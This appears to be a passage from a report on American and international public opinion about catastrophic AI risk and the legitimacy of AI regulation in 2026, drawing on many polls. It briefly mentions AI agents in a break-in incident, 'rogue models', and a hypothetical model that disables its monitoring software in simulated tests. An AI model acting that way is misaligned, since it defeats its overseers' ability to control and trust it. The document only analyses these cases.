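The Hugging Face break-in fits this description well. Nobody died, and a burglary of the same size by human hackers would soon have been forgotten. It mattered to Engagious's participants because of what it suggested about later systems. But the same incident can be interpreted differently. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) argues that calling the AI agents a civilisation or a conspiracy makes them sound human and distracts from OpenAI's own failures, and that the real danger is poor safeguards. Readers who agree with Olson will want OpenAI held to account, while those who accept the alarmed reading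 will want AI development slowed, though the same event frightened both. The Lawfare contributor thought OpenAI hadn't staged the incident but had turned a security failure into a story about how capable its models were.

"Amplification" is a slightly misleading word here because it suggests that there is a correct level of concern and that society has gone above it. For food additives or X-rays, researchers can compare public concern with the number of injuries. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe, so the framework can describe how a warning grew without showing that it grew too large. It is also loose enough to fit nearly any outcome. If nobody had cared about the break-in, one could have said that the stations had reduced its effect.

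### September 2026

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press. Hubinger and Marks then gave reporters more to go on than one man's opinion. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. The BBC interviewed Coxon on the Saturday, the same day Amodei published his essay. President Trump dismissed the fear of extinction as a hoax, but public disagreement can spread a warning further than agreement does. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention, which the chief executives' calls for a slowdown then increased.

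Hinton's departure from Google had far less effect, though he was by far the more eminent of the two. The Fortune writer thinks this is because in May 2023 people were still mostly astonished by ChatGPT, then five months old, and politicians couldn't talk about extinction without harming their careers. YouGov's figures fit this explanation, since concern about extinction from AI didn't rise between April and November 2023, even though Hinton resigned and the extinction statement came out in those months. By 2026 many more people had used AI, and there had been a summer of stories about rogue models. If the explanation is right, a speaker's standing matters less than whether the audience has already seen something that makes the claim believable.

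That month's polls found high levels of concern, but they do not establish that the warnings caused it. SmarterArticles writes that the September week "did move the numbers", but the earlier poll it cites, Yahoo's from October 2025, asked a different question from Public First's. Measuring a rise would require results for the same question from August, and Public First's results include no earlier poll for comparison.

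Even a proven rise wouldn't have a single cause. Public First's interviews began four days after Hubinger's post and one day after Amodei's essay. OpenAI was releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in the same period, and the break-in was still in the news. Quinnipiac's results came out at the end of the month, after the president had also commented. A poll taken after all of this can only measure the combined effect of these events and what people already thought.

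Asking the same panel the same question in August and September could have shown who changed their minds. Comparing people who had seen Coxon's posts with people who hadn't would still have been risky, because those already worried about AI were more likely to come across them. The cleanest test would have been a poll already under way on the night of 8 September, with interviews spread at random over the days before and after. It could have detected a sudden jump, though within a day any effect of Hubinger's post would have been mixed in with it.

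## Politics, values and country

Six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, President Trump told Americans that the danger was a hoax. Few could check either claim, but nearly all already had an opinion of Trump. The theory of cultural cognition predicts that people in this position will mostly adopt the beliefs of people like themselves.

### Cultural cognition and climate change

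Cultural cognition is the tendency to fit beliefs about risk to the values of one's group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues developed the idea from the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that societies choose which dangers to fear partly to protect their way of life. Kahan's team places people on two scales. One runs from hierarchical (comfortable with rank and authority) to egalitarian, and the other runs from individualist to communitarian (believing that society should look after its members). Hierarchical individualists tend to admire the people who run industry and to dislike regulation, so they have a motive to doubt that industry is dangerous, while egalitarian communitarians have a motive to believe that it is.

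Following the group can make sense for the individual. A rancher's opinion about global warming has no effect on the climate, but if he tells his neighbours that they are ruining the planet, he may lose friends and customers.

The best-known test is a 2012 study in which about 1,500 Americans rated the risk of climate change and answered questions that measured their scientific knowledge and skill with numbers. Those who knew the most disagreed the most, when they should have agreed if people dismissed climate change because they misunderstood the science. As knowledge increased, concern rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians and fell among hierarchical individualists.

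An earlier experiment by the same group is closer to the case of AI because it dealt with nanotechnology, which most participants knew little about. Those who read nothing about it held similar views whatever their values. Among those who read a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits, individualists gave more weight to the benefits and egalitarians to the risks.

Critics dispute both the size of the effect and its cause. Lennart Sjöberg found that people's world-views explained only a few per cent of the differences in how much risk they saw. The psychologist Sander van der Linden objects that the theory is nearly circular, because the scales that measure values include political opinions much like the ones they are supposed to explain.

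Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that two people who start with different beliefs can read the same evidence honestly and still disagree, because each trusts sources that have seemed reliable before. A conservative who already distrusts climate scientists will give their next report little weight, even if he has no wish to please his neighbours. When an experiment shows that groups respond differently to the same text, it is hard to tell whether the cause is prior beliefs or group loyalty.

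### Whether AI follows the pattern

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. The 17-point gap is too large to be chance in a survey of YouGov's usual size, and at first sight it resembles the political divide over climate change.

Attitudes to AI fit the theory less well. Conservatives have not become more dismissive, and in 2023 they were no less concerned than liberals, even though free enterprise was building the technology. Answers to a Pew Research Center question about AI in daily life are even harder to explain by values. According to a Pew analysis reposted on the blog prorevnews (2026), Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans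 and 51% of Democrats, after concern had fallen nine points among Republicans since 2023 and risen steadily among Democrats.

Political values do not reverse in two years, but the presidency changed parties. Joe Biden was president in 2023, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in 2025. People may worry more about a powerful technology when their political opponents oversee it. Experience with AI could also have contributed, since YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) found that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of the very liberal. These surveys cannot show which explanation is right.

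Politics also explains much less about individuals than a 17-point gap suggests. In a hypothetical group with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, where 61% of the liberals and 44% of the conservatives were concerned, political side would account for only about 3% of the variation in who was concerned. The 39% of liberals who were not concerned and the 44% of conservatives who were would disagree with most of their own side.

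Travis M. found something similar in *What's scaring people about AI?*, a report for the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, such as misinformation, job losses and autonomous weapons. Twelve characteristics, including age, gender, education, income, religion and politics, together explained 8% of the differences in people's average concern. Women and spiritual people were slightly more concerned, but politics had no reliable effect.

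The analysis included three political scales that overlap heavily (general, social and fiscal conservatism), which makes it hard for any one of them to stand out. But politics was also only weakly related to the individual concerns. Conservatives worried a little less about AI worsening inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16), and the other 14 concerns showed no notable link to politics. However, average concern about 16 problems doesn't measure alarm about catastrophe, and the sample came from an online recruitment platform a year before the parties' leaders were arguing about extinction.

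The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) shows how much the apparent partisan division over AI regulation depends on whether a question mentions politicians. In February and March 2026, majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

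AI doesn't yet seem to be closely associated with either party. In Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy. Cultural cognition predicts that people adopt their group's position, but they can't do that until they know what it is.

### The "hoax" posts

On 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax, according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026). He argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres.

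Six of Trump's posts that day called the danger some kind of hoax or attacked the people warning of it. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report, says that he compared the fear to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia, and called opponents of the technology traitors. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, points out that Trump's movement has discussed its enemies in these terms for a decade. Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic, so a loyal Republican who believed in the danger would now be agreeing with the other side.

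Such a message would probably work. Shortly after Trump first took office, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told randomly chosen Americans that he supported a policy. On average, this made Republicans more supportive of the policy, whether it was conservative or liberal.

More than a dozen Republican members of Congress, however, took the risks of AI seriously, according to a report by the broadcaster MS NOW relayed in Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Republican voters did not immediately follow Trump either. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September, straight after the posts, found that 73% of Republicans gave priority to safety in AI and 18% to innovation. While 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, only 40% approved of his handling of AI,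 and 42% were unsure.

Later polls found larger gaps between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. Later that month, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* had already found a nine-point gap in the spring on whether a technology would end the human race.

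| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What people said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 17 February to 20 March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| YouGov | 18 February to 1 March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| Annenberg | 16 June to 19 July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Public First for Politico | 13 to 15 September | Moderate or higher risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
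| *Trump and AI* | 15 to 16 September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| YouGov | 18 to 21 September | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The gaps range from 9 to 24 points before the posts and from 7 to 24 in the polls that ended after them. No question in the table was asked both before and after the posts, so these polls can't show whether Republicans followed Trump. For example, 29% called the risks very serious, but that share could have been 40% a week earlier. Someone can also think the extinction risk is a hoax and still want safe chatbots for their children, so a large majority for safety doesn't prove that Republicans rejected what Trump said.

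The Annenberg researchers interviewed the same 1,241 people in the spring and the summer, and the centre's August report compares each person's answers. A third round in October could have shown whether the Republicans in that group became calmer after the posts, and whether those who most admired Trump changed the most. Trump would not have welcomed the change between the first two rounds, when the share of Republicans who opposed building a data centre in their area rose from 39% to 54%.

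Trump then softened his position. On 4 October, the Washington Examiner reported, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI under the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". All the polls in the table predate these statements, so they cannot show whether Republicans changed their minds in response.

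In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October, three days after Trump announced the new force, most voters thought that neither his administration nor Congress was taking AI risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

### Agreeing on the danger but not on slowing down

The clearest political disagreement may be about China. Public First's poll for Politico asked whether slowing AI down to reduce the danger would be acceptable if the United States might then fall behind other countries. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Americans were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, and that Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

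According to Landymore, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters in the poll agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause its development, while 28% and 40% wanted to continue because of the benefits. Since 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, at least 16% must have seen that risk without supporting a pause. By the same calculation, this is true of at least 12% of Harris voters. The most extreme answer, being "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, was equally common in both groups, at 17%.

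A person can consistently fear an AI catastrophe and oppose a pause that only America observes. Suppose a voter puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if American companies stay ahead and 13% if Chinese ones overtake them. She would expect a pause by America alone to raise the risk by letting Chinese companies overtake, but she would support a pause by both countries if it cut the chance to 4%. Her numbers could be wrong, but her disagreement with someone who wants an immediate American pause would be about how China would behave, which is as much a judgement about foreign policy as about AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a related point in September, endorsing slower development but saying the industry would need the government's help with international coordination.

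How a pollster describes the cost has a large effect on the answers:

- In December 2025, 80% of voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development to manage the risks and 20% preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead.
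- In September, 86% told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

Fox's careful option mentioned no drawback, and Quinnipiac's question mentioned only delay, whereas Politico's respondents had to accept the possibility of falling behind. Swartz's question also raised that possibility, yet a majority still favored strict rules, perhaps because "stricter regulation" sounds milder than slowing down. AP-NORC's poll points the same way as Politico's. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but the parties differed more on competition with other countries.

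### Left, right and authoritarian in Britain

Political differences over AI need not come from party leaders. In *BSA 42*, a British Social Attitudes chapter, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian. Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. Subtracting the concern rating from the benefit rating gives a score between −3 and +3.

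| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Deciding who qualifies for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Left-wing and right-wing respondents differed most over the state's use of AI on particular people, such as suspects and benefit claimants. They differed little over large language models, the technology behind most of the recent warnings. Right-wing respondents were more positive about seven of the eight uses, mainly because they were less concerned, as the two sides often saw similar benefits. For example, 36% of left-wing and 35% of right-wing respondents thought mental health chatbots beneficial, but 68% of left-wing and 59% of right-wing respondents were concerned about them. Politics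 was still linked to these scores, though fairly weakly, after Sippy and colleagues allowed for age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills.

In the British survey, support for regulating AI was equally high on the left and the right. Earlier American research that Sippy and colleagues cite found that conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed regulating it. Political views can therefore affect which remedies people accept, separately from how dangerous they think AI is, as they did in the Politico poll. The British survey did not ask about catastrophe, so its findings are only indirect evidence about attitudes to that risk.

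### Differences between countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In spring 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of people in the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, with Australia, Brazil and Greece close behind, compared with 16% in South Korea. In a typical country about a third were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited, and most of the rest felt both equally.

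Other international surveys have found similar differences. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. A 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, published in 2025, found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. These surveys cover AI in general, so they don't measure how alarmed people in each country are about catastrophe. Someone in Shanghai who likes AI products could still fear that humans will lose control of AI.

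Trust in government is one plausible explanation for the differences between countries. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI well, and few were mainly concerned about AI. Only 22% of Greeks trusted theirs, and nearly half were mainly concerned. But the affect heuristic could produce the same pattern, if people who like AI also think well of those who regulate it.

Economic growth may also explain some of the differences between countries. Where new technology has come with rising incomes, people may expect the same of AI. Brazil and South Korea don't fit this explanation well, though, because Brazil is an emerging economy with a lot of concern and South Korea is a rich one with very little.

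A third explanation is that cultures tell different stories about machines. Western audiences grew up with Frankenstein's monster and *The Terminator*, while Japan's most famous robot is the kindly Astro Boy. Some Americans in Engagious's focus groups kept mentioning films when they discussed the danger. But Hollywood films have been popular in Asia too, and when Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes to robots in the 2000s, Japanese respondents were less enthusiastic than the stereotype suggests.

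Some of the differences between countries may come from the surveys themselves. "Concerned", "nervous" and "worried" don't have exact equivalents in every language, and a translator may have to choose between a word for mild unease and one for fear. East Asian respondents tend to choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do, and most South Koreans chose the middle answer to Pew's question, "equally concerned and excited". In poorer countries, the people in Ipsos's online samples are more urban, educated and connected than the population, and may be unusually keen on AI.

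Researchers can partly correct for differences in how people use a survey scale. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues developed a method for doing this with questions about health and political freedom. Researchers describe an imaginary person and ask everyone to rate her on the same scale they use for themselves. For AI, she might be a woman who thinks about the dangers once a week and has begun to lose sleep. If Koreans call her "somewhat concerned" and Italians call her "very concerned", the two groups are using the words differently, and researchers can adjust their other answers to account for this. No international survey appears to have done this for AI.

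## What divided opinion means for the legitimacy of AI governance

A government that regulates AI has to apply the same rules to people who expect a catastrophe and people who think the idea is a hoax. Many of the people who face higher prices or delayed products as a result will see no danger that justifies the rules. The rules therefore need a good deal of legitimacy, meaning that people accept them as rightfully made even when they dislike them.

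### Where legitimacy comes from

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that reflect what people want, and output legitimacy from decisions that solve their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, also writing about the European Union, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between the election and the result. It depends on whether officials are open, answer for their decisions and listen to those affected. Schmidt argued that a good process can't make a policy legitimate if people reject it or it fails, but that secrecy or corruption can discredit a popular policy that works.

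Output legitimacy is especially hard to earn for a rule against a catastrophe that has never happened. A minister who lowers a speed limit can compare road deaths before and after. But suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and a law requiring safety tests would halve that chance if it works. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would be about 95% if the law works and 90% if it does nothing. A voter who began by thinking the law was as likely to work as not should be only 51% sure that it works after those ten years. It would take 218 years without a catastrophe for her to be 75% sure.

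The costs of AI regulation would be visible from the first month, but its benefits might be disputed, as happened with the millennium bug. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or were never necessary.

Regulators can produce smaller results that people can see, such as when testers discover that a model would help a novice make a pathogen and the company fixes it before release. But unless the public hears about such cases, it can't tell a successful testing programme from a useless one. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account might teach someone how to make the pathogen and companies will object to revealing trade secrets. Officials could still publish what they test for, how many models failed and what happened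 next.

Input legitimacy requires people to have views that a government can follow. Concern about extinction varies a great deal with the wording of the question, and some respondents make up an answer on the spot. Opinions of AI in general are firmer than this might suggest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed some people in both spring and summer 2026, and their answers on whether AI's impact on the country would be good or bad had a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds. That is almost as high as the 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month, which is a question about behaviour rather than opinion.

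It is also hard to decide who should count as "the people". If the danger is real, it threatens everyone alive, and only about 4% of them live in the United States, where much of the most advanced AI comes from.

### The dispute over lay fears

If public fear of AI were mostly a mistake, officials would have less reason to follow it. Paul Slovic, who mapped the dimensions of dread and unknown risk, and Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran President Obama's regulatory review office, have disagreed about this for years.

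Slovic's best argument is that experts have to make value judgements before they can count anything. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell steeply per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. A mine owner and a miners' union could each have good reasons to prefer a different measure. A simple count of deaths also gives the same weight to a skier who breaks her neck and a child poisoned by a factory next door. Lay people tend to care whether the victims agreed to the risk and share in its benefits, and whether a single accident could kill thousands. Slovic regards these as legitimate concerns that the statistics leave out.

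Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in 10,000 could still reasonably object that a few companies are imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it and will see little of the profit.

Sunstein's best argument is that strong feelings make people neglect probability. In one experiment he relies on, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. When other students were asked about a more frightening outcome, a painful but harmless electric shock, the probability hardly mattered. Their median answers were $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance.

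If voters think like this, Sunstein argues, politicians will pass expensive laws against vivid but remote dangers and ignore dull ones that kill more people. He and the economist Timur Kuran described how alarm can build up when people worry partly because others do. Sunstein wants officials to weigh a precaution's benefits against its costs, including any new dangers it creates. A pause in AI development, for example, could let a less careful country take the lead.

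In 2006 Slovic, Dan Kahan, the leading researcher on cultural cognition, and two other colleagues replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy*. They objected that he treated citizens' values as errors for experts to correct, which would leave experts to settle the questions that most belong in democratic debate. Slovic had also surveyed toxicologists and found that those in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than their colleagues in universities or government did. AI experts' judgements could also vary with their employer, since many of them work for the companies they would be judging.

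Sunstein answered that whether a chemical causes cancer is a question of fact, and that people who fear it are usually trying to get the fact right. They can argue openly for consent and fairness as values without overstating the probability of harm. Similarly, the unfairness of imposing AI risk on everyone does not affect whether a trained system would deceive the people overseeing it.

Both replies are good, but Slovic's is stronger on who may impose a risk on whom, and Sunstein's on how large the risk is. Sunstein's remedy needs experts who can estimate the risk, though, and AI researchers' estimates range from nearly zero to far above their median of 5%. His 2005 book *Laws of Fear* makes an exception for cases like this. When regulators can't assign a probability to a possible catastrophe, he thinks it can be reasonable to guard against the worst outcome, provided they take account of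 what this costs. Someone who accepts his criticism of public fear may therefore still support strict rules on AI.

People can also fear a risk too little, though much of this debate is about excessive fear. In the 1970s, Howard Kunreuther found that most homeowners in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, even though the federal government heavily subsidised it. Sunstein accepts that people often treat a small probability as zero when nothing makes the outcome vivid. No AI catastrophe has happened, so people could easily treat that risk the same way. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of American voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, which seems a weak reaction given their own estimate.

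Anyone who tells officials to discount alarm because it is emotional should also discount calm that comes from never having thought about the risk. A legislature that follows public opinion closely could also do a lot about AI but hardly anything about catastrophe, for example by restricting data centres and children's access to chatbots, which are more popular causes.

### What people ask for

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll of late September 2026, 64% said so and 8% said it was developing too slowly, Labow reports. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found similar results in February, with 63% saying AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Another 16% chose "not sure", which Pew offered as an answer. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who thought the pace was too fast was about 75% in February and 65% in September. The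 polls differ too much to show a fall, but they provide no evidence that September's resignations and warnings made this view more common.

AP-NORC also asked what the government should treat as important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting American workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. People could call all of these important, so the answers show an order of preference but not what anyone would give up.

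Support for stopping AI development, at least temporarily, depends heavily on which alternatives a survey offers. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports the highest figure in the table below, and the lowest comes from a survey that let people choose a milder option.

| Poll | Date | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July to August 2025 | For or against a temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
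| Bryson Gillette | September to October 2025 | Support for an immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds in support |
| Public First for Politico | September 2026 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | One of four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

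Verasight's poll didn't offer slowing down as an answer, so respondents who wanted that had to decide whether a pause was close enough. If four in five of the Americans who chose slowing down in Quinnipiac's poll would accept a temporary pause when nothing milder was available, support for a pause in that poll would also be about 67%. CBS News concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A politician who cites the 67% as a mandate for a halt is probably counting many people who would prefer something less drastic.

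Independent safety standards have much wider support than a pause. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans backed such standards and 9% opposed them, while 91% called "guardrails" in general important.

### Agreeing on rules for different reasons

These majorities are too large to consist only of people who fear extinction. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 25% of Americans were not concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Even if everyone who opposed the standards came from that group, 16% of Americans would be neither concerned about extinction nor opposed to the standards. On a small scale, participants in Engagious's focus groups who didn't worry about catastrophe also backed safety measures.

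The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That included 83% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, but also 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. The roughly 22% of the public who expected a very negative impact contributed about 18 of the 65 points, and the 20% who expected a somewhat negative impact contributed at most 20. At least 27 points therefore came from people who expected AI's effect to be good or mixed, or who weren't sure. Some of them may still give catastrophe a serious chance, because the question about impact covered AI as a whole over the next ten years.

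Sunstein calls this kind of consensus an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision without agreeing on the reason for it. He thinks much law works this way, because a society that had to settle its deepest disagreements first would never pass anything. A law requiring companies to have their models tested by outsiders could win votes from a woman who fears human extinction, a father worried about what chatbots tell his children, and a retired officer who wants to keep dangerous software from foreign spies.

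They will start to disagree when the first results arrive. Suppose a model is safe for children and well protected against theft, but disables the software that monitors it in one of every 200 simulated tasks. The father and the officer might release it, but the woman would want to block the release. A vague law postpones that argument until officials have to decide what counts as failing. Officials can't then appeal to the 86%, who agreed only that there should be standards.

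Agreement can also weaken when pollsters mention a downside, but the only downside in Quinnipiac's question was delay. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so for many of them delay was another reason to say yes.

Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports a more demanding test by Fathom, an AI governance non-profit. In January and February 2026, 2,036 people rated 20 principles for a good future with AI. They then considered the same principles with a drawback attached, such as legal liability for companies or a cost to taxpayers, and finally chose between competing positions. Child safety, corporate accountability and standards that outsiders can verify stayed popular in both parties when the drawbacks were explicit. But support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% once it required the United States to give up some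 control.

Fox News (2026) found a similar reluctance in May, when 51% of registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

| Proposal | Cost named | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards (Quinnipiac) | Slower development | 86% in support |
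| Stricter regulation (Swartz) | China may take the lead | A majority in support |
| International cooperation (Axios) | None | 47% in support |
| International cooperation (Axios) | The United States gives up some control | 34% in support |

Politico's question about falling behind other countries, which split Americans, also fits this pattern. Swartz found that most voters want to keep America's lead in AI. A person can accept some risk of falling behind, though, without wanting to share control with foreign governments. A country can test chatbots for children effectively on its own, but preventing a rogue system or an engineered pathogen may require several governments to restrain their own companies and inspect each other's. The public agrees least on international rules like these, which people alarmed about catastrophe may need most.

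### Who should decide

People who want more regulation don't necessarily trust the government to provide it. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of American adults had a lot or some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or none. The Next Web (2026) reports that when Pew asked about the same subject in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust.

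In February 2026 Pew Research Center, using different wording, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% when it last asked that question in 2024. Only those two figures are directly comparable. CBS News (2026) found a similar total in May, when 47% thought government policy probably would not ensure the appropriate use of AI and 20% thought it certainly would not.

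Doubt about the government rose only slightly overall because it moved in opposite directions in the two parties. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that doubt fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans between 2024 and 2026, and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Like concern about AI in daily life, doubt changed with the presidency, which suggests that many people were judging who was in office more than any regulator. A rule that depends on confidence in the current administration may lose much of its support if the next election changes the party in power.

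Pew's survey and Annenberg's both began on 17 February 2026. If their results are comparable, at least 32% of Americans both wanted more regulation and doubted that the government could regulate well, because the two shares, 65% and 67%, add up to 132%. Changing the party in power wouldn't satisfy all of them. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped.

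A survey by Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with the companies developing the technology fourth. The companies came first among people who scored low on the survey's test of knowledge about AI's abilities, and among the roughly one in six respondents who were content for development to continue as it was.

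Axios reports that Fathom's respondents also trusted independent experts and non-profits more than politicians or technology companies to set the rules. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, only 11% of voters wanted the president to regulate AI. Men and voters over 65 leaned towards Congress, while women and younger voters leaned towards the industry. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked which level of government should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and the other third weren't sure.

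An independent scientific regulator is the obvious response to these polls, and it fits Sunstein's view that experts should have more say. But it would also move decisions further from voters. People accept this from central banks partly because they can see the inflation rate and judge the bankers by it. If the danger from AI never materialised, its regulator would have no such figure, so people would have to judge it by how openly it worked and how fairly it treated companies and the public. Public support for international bodies also needs testing, since Fathom's respondents became less favourable to cooperation when it meant giving up control.

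### The American testing framework

The United States began building a system to test AI models in 2026, and the process has been far less open than public support for the system would allow. In June President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading AI models up to 30 days before release, and that ruled out any licensing requirement. AIPI (2026), an institute that commissions polls on AI policy, surveyed Americans on 10 and 11 June, and one question described the government as "working with major AI companies" to let its experts test advanced AI.

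On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice, whatever it was called in the order. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

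The government's actions seemed to match public opinion, since nearly nine in ten Americans want AI companies to meet safety standards. But those Americans were asked about independent standards, and a department that answers to the president isn't independent of him. Two-thirds already doubted the government's competence. Someone who supports testing could reasonably object to officials using powers meant for exports to decide case by case which company may sell its product.

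The administration has a reasonable defence. Models improve within months, while Congress can take years to write a law. Test results may reveal weaknesses that criminals or foreign governments could use, and companies share more with officials who keep their secrets. If a model really was dangerous in June, a public hearing would have been a poor way to deal with it.

The rules themselves don't need to be secret. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes its reviewers' assessments of the medicines it approves, with trade secrets removed. Officials could similarly publish what would make a model fail, who decides and how a company can appeal, while withholding the details of the tests. Otherwise, a company can't tell whether it has broken a rule or annoyed an official, and voters can't tell whether the government treats friendly and critical companies the same way.

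The secrecy also prevents the framework from getting credit for success. People alarmed about AI can see the 19 days in June as a danger averted, while people who dismiss the risk can see them as an abuse of power by officials who believed the hype. Even a brief account of what officials found would give both groups evidence that could change their minds.

### What people conclude after deliberating

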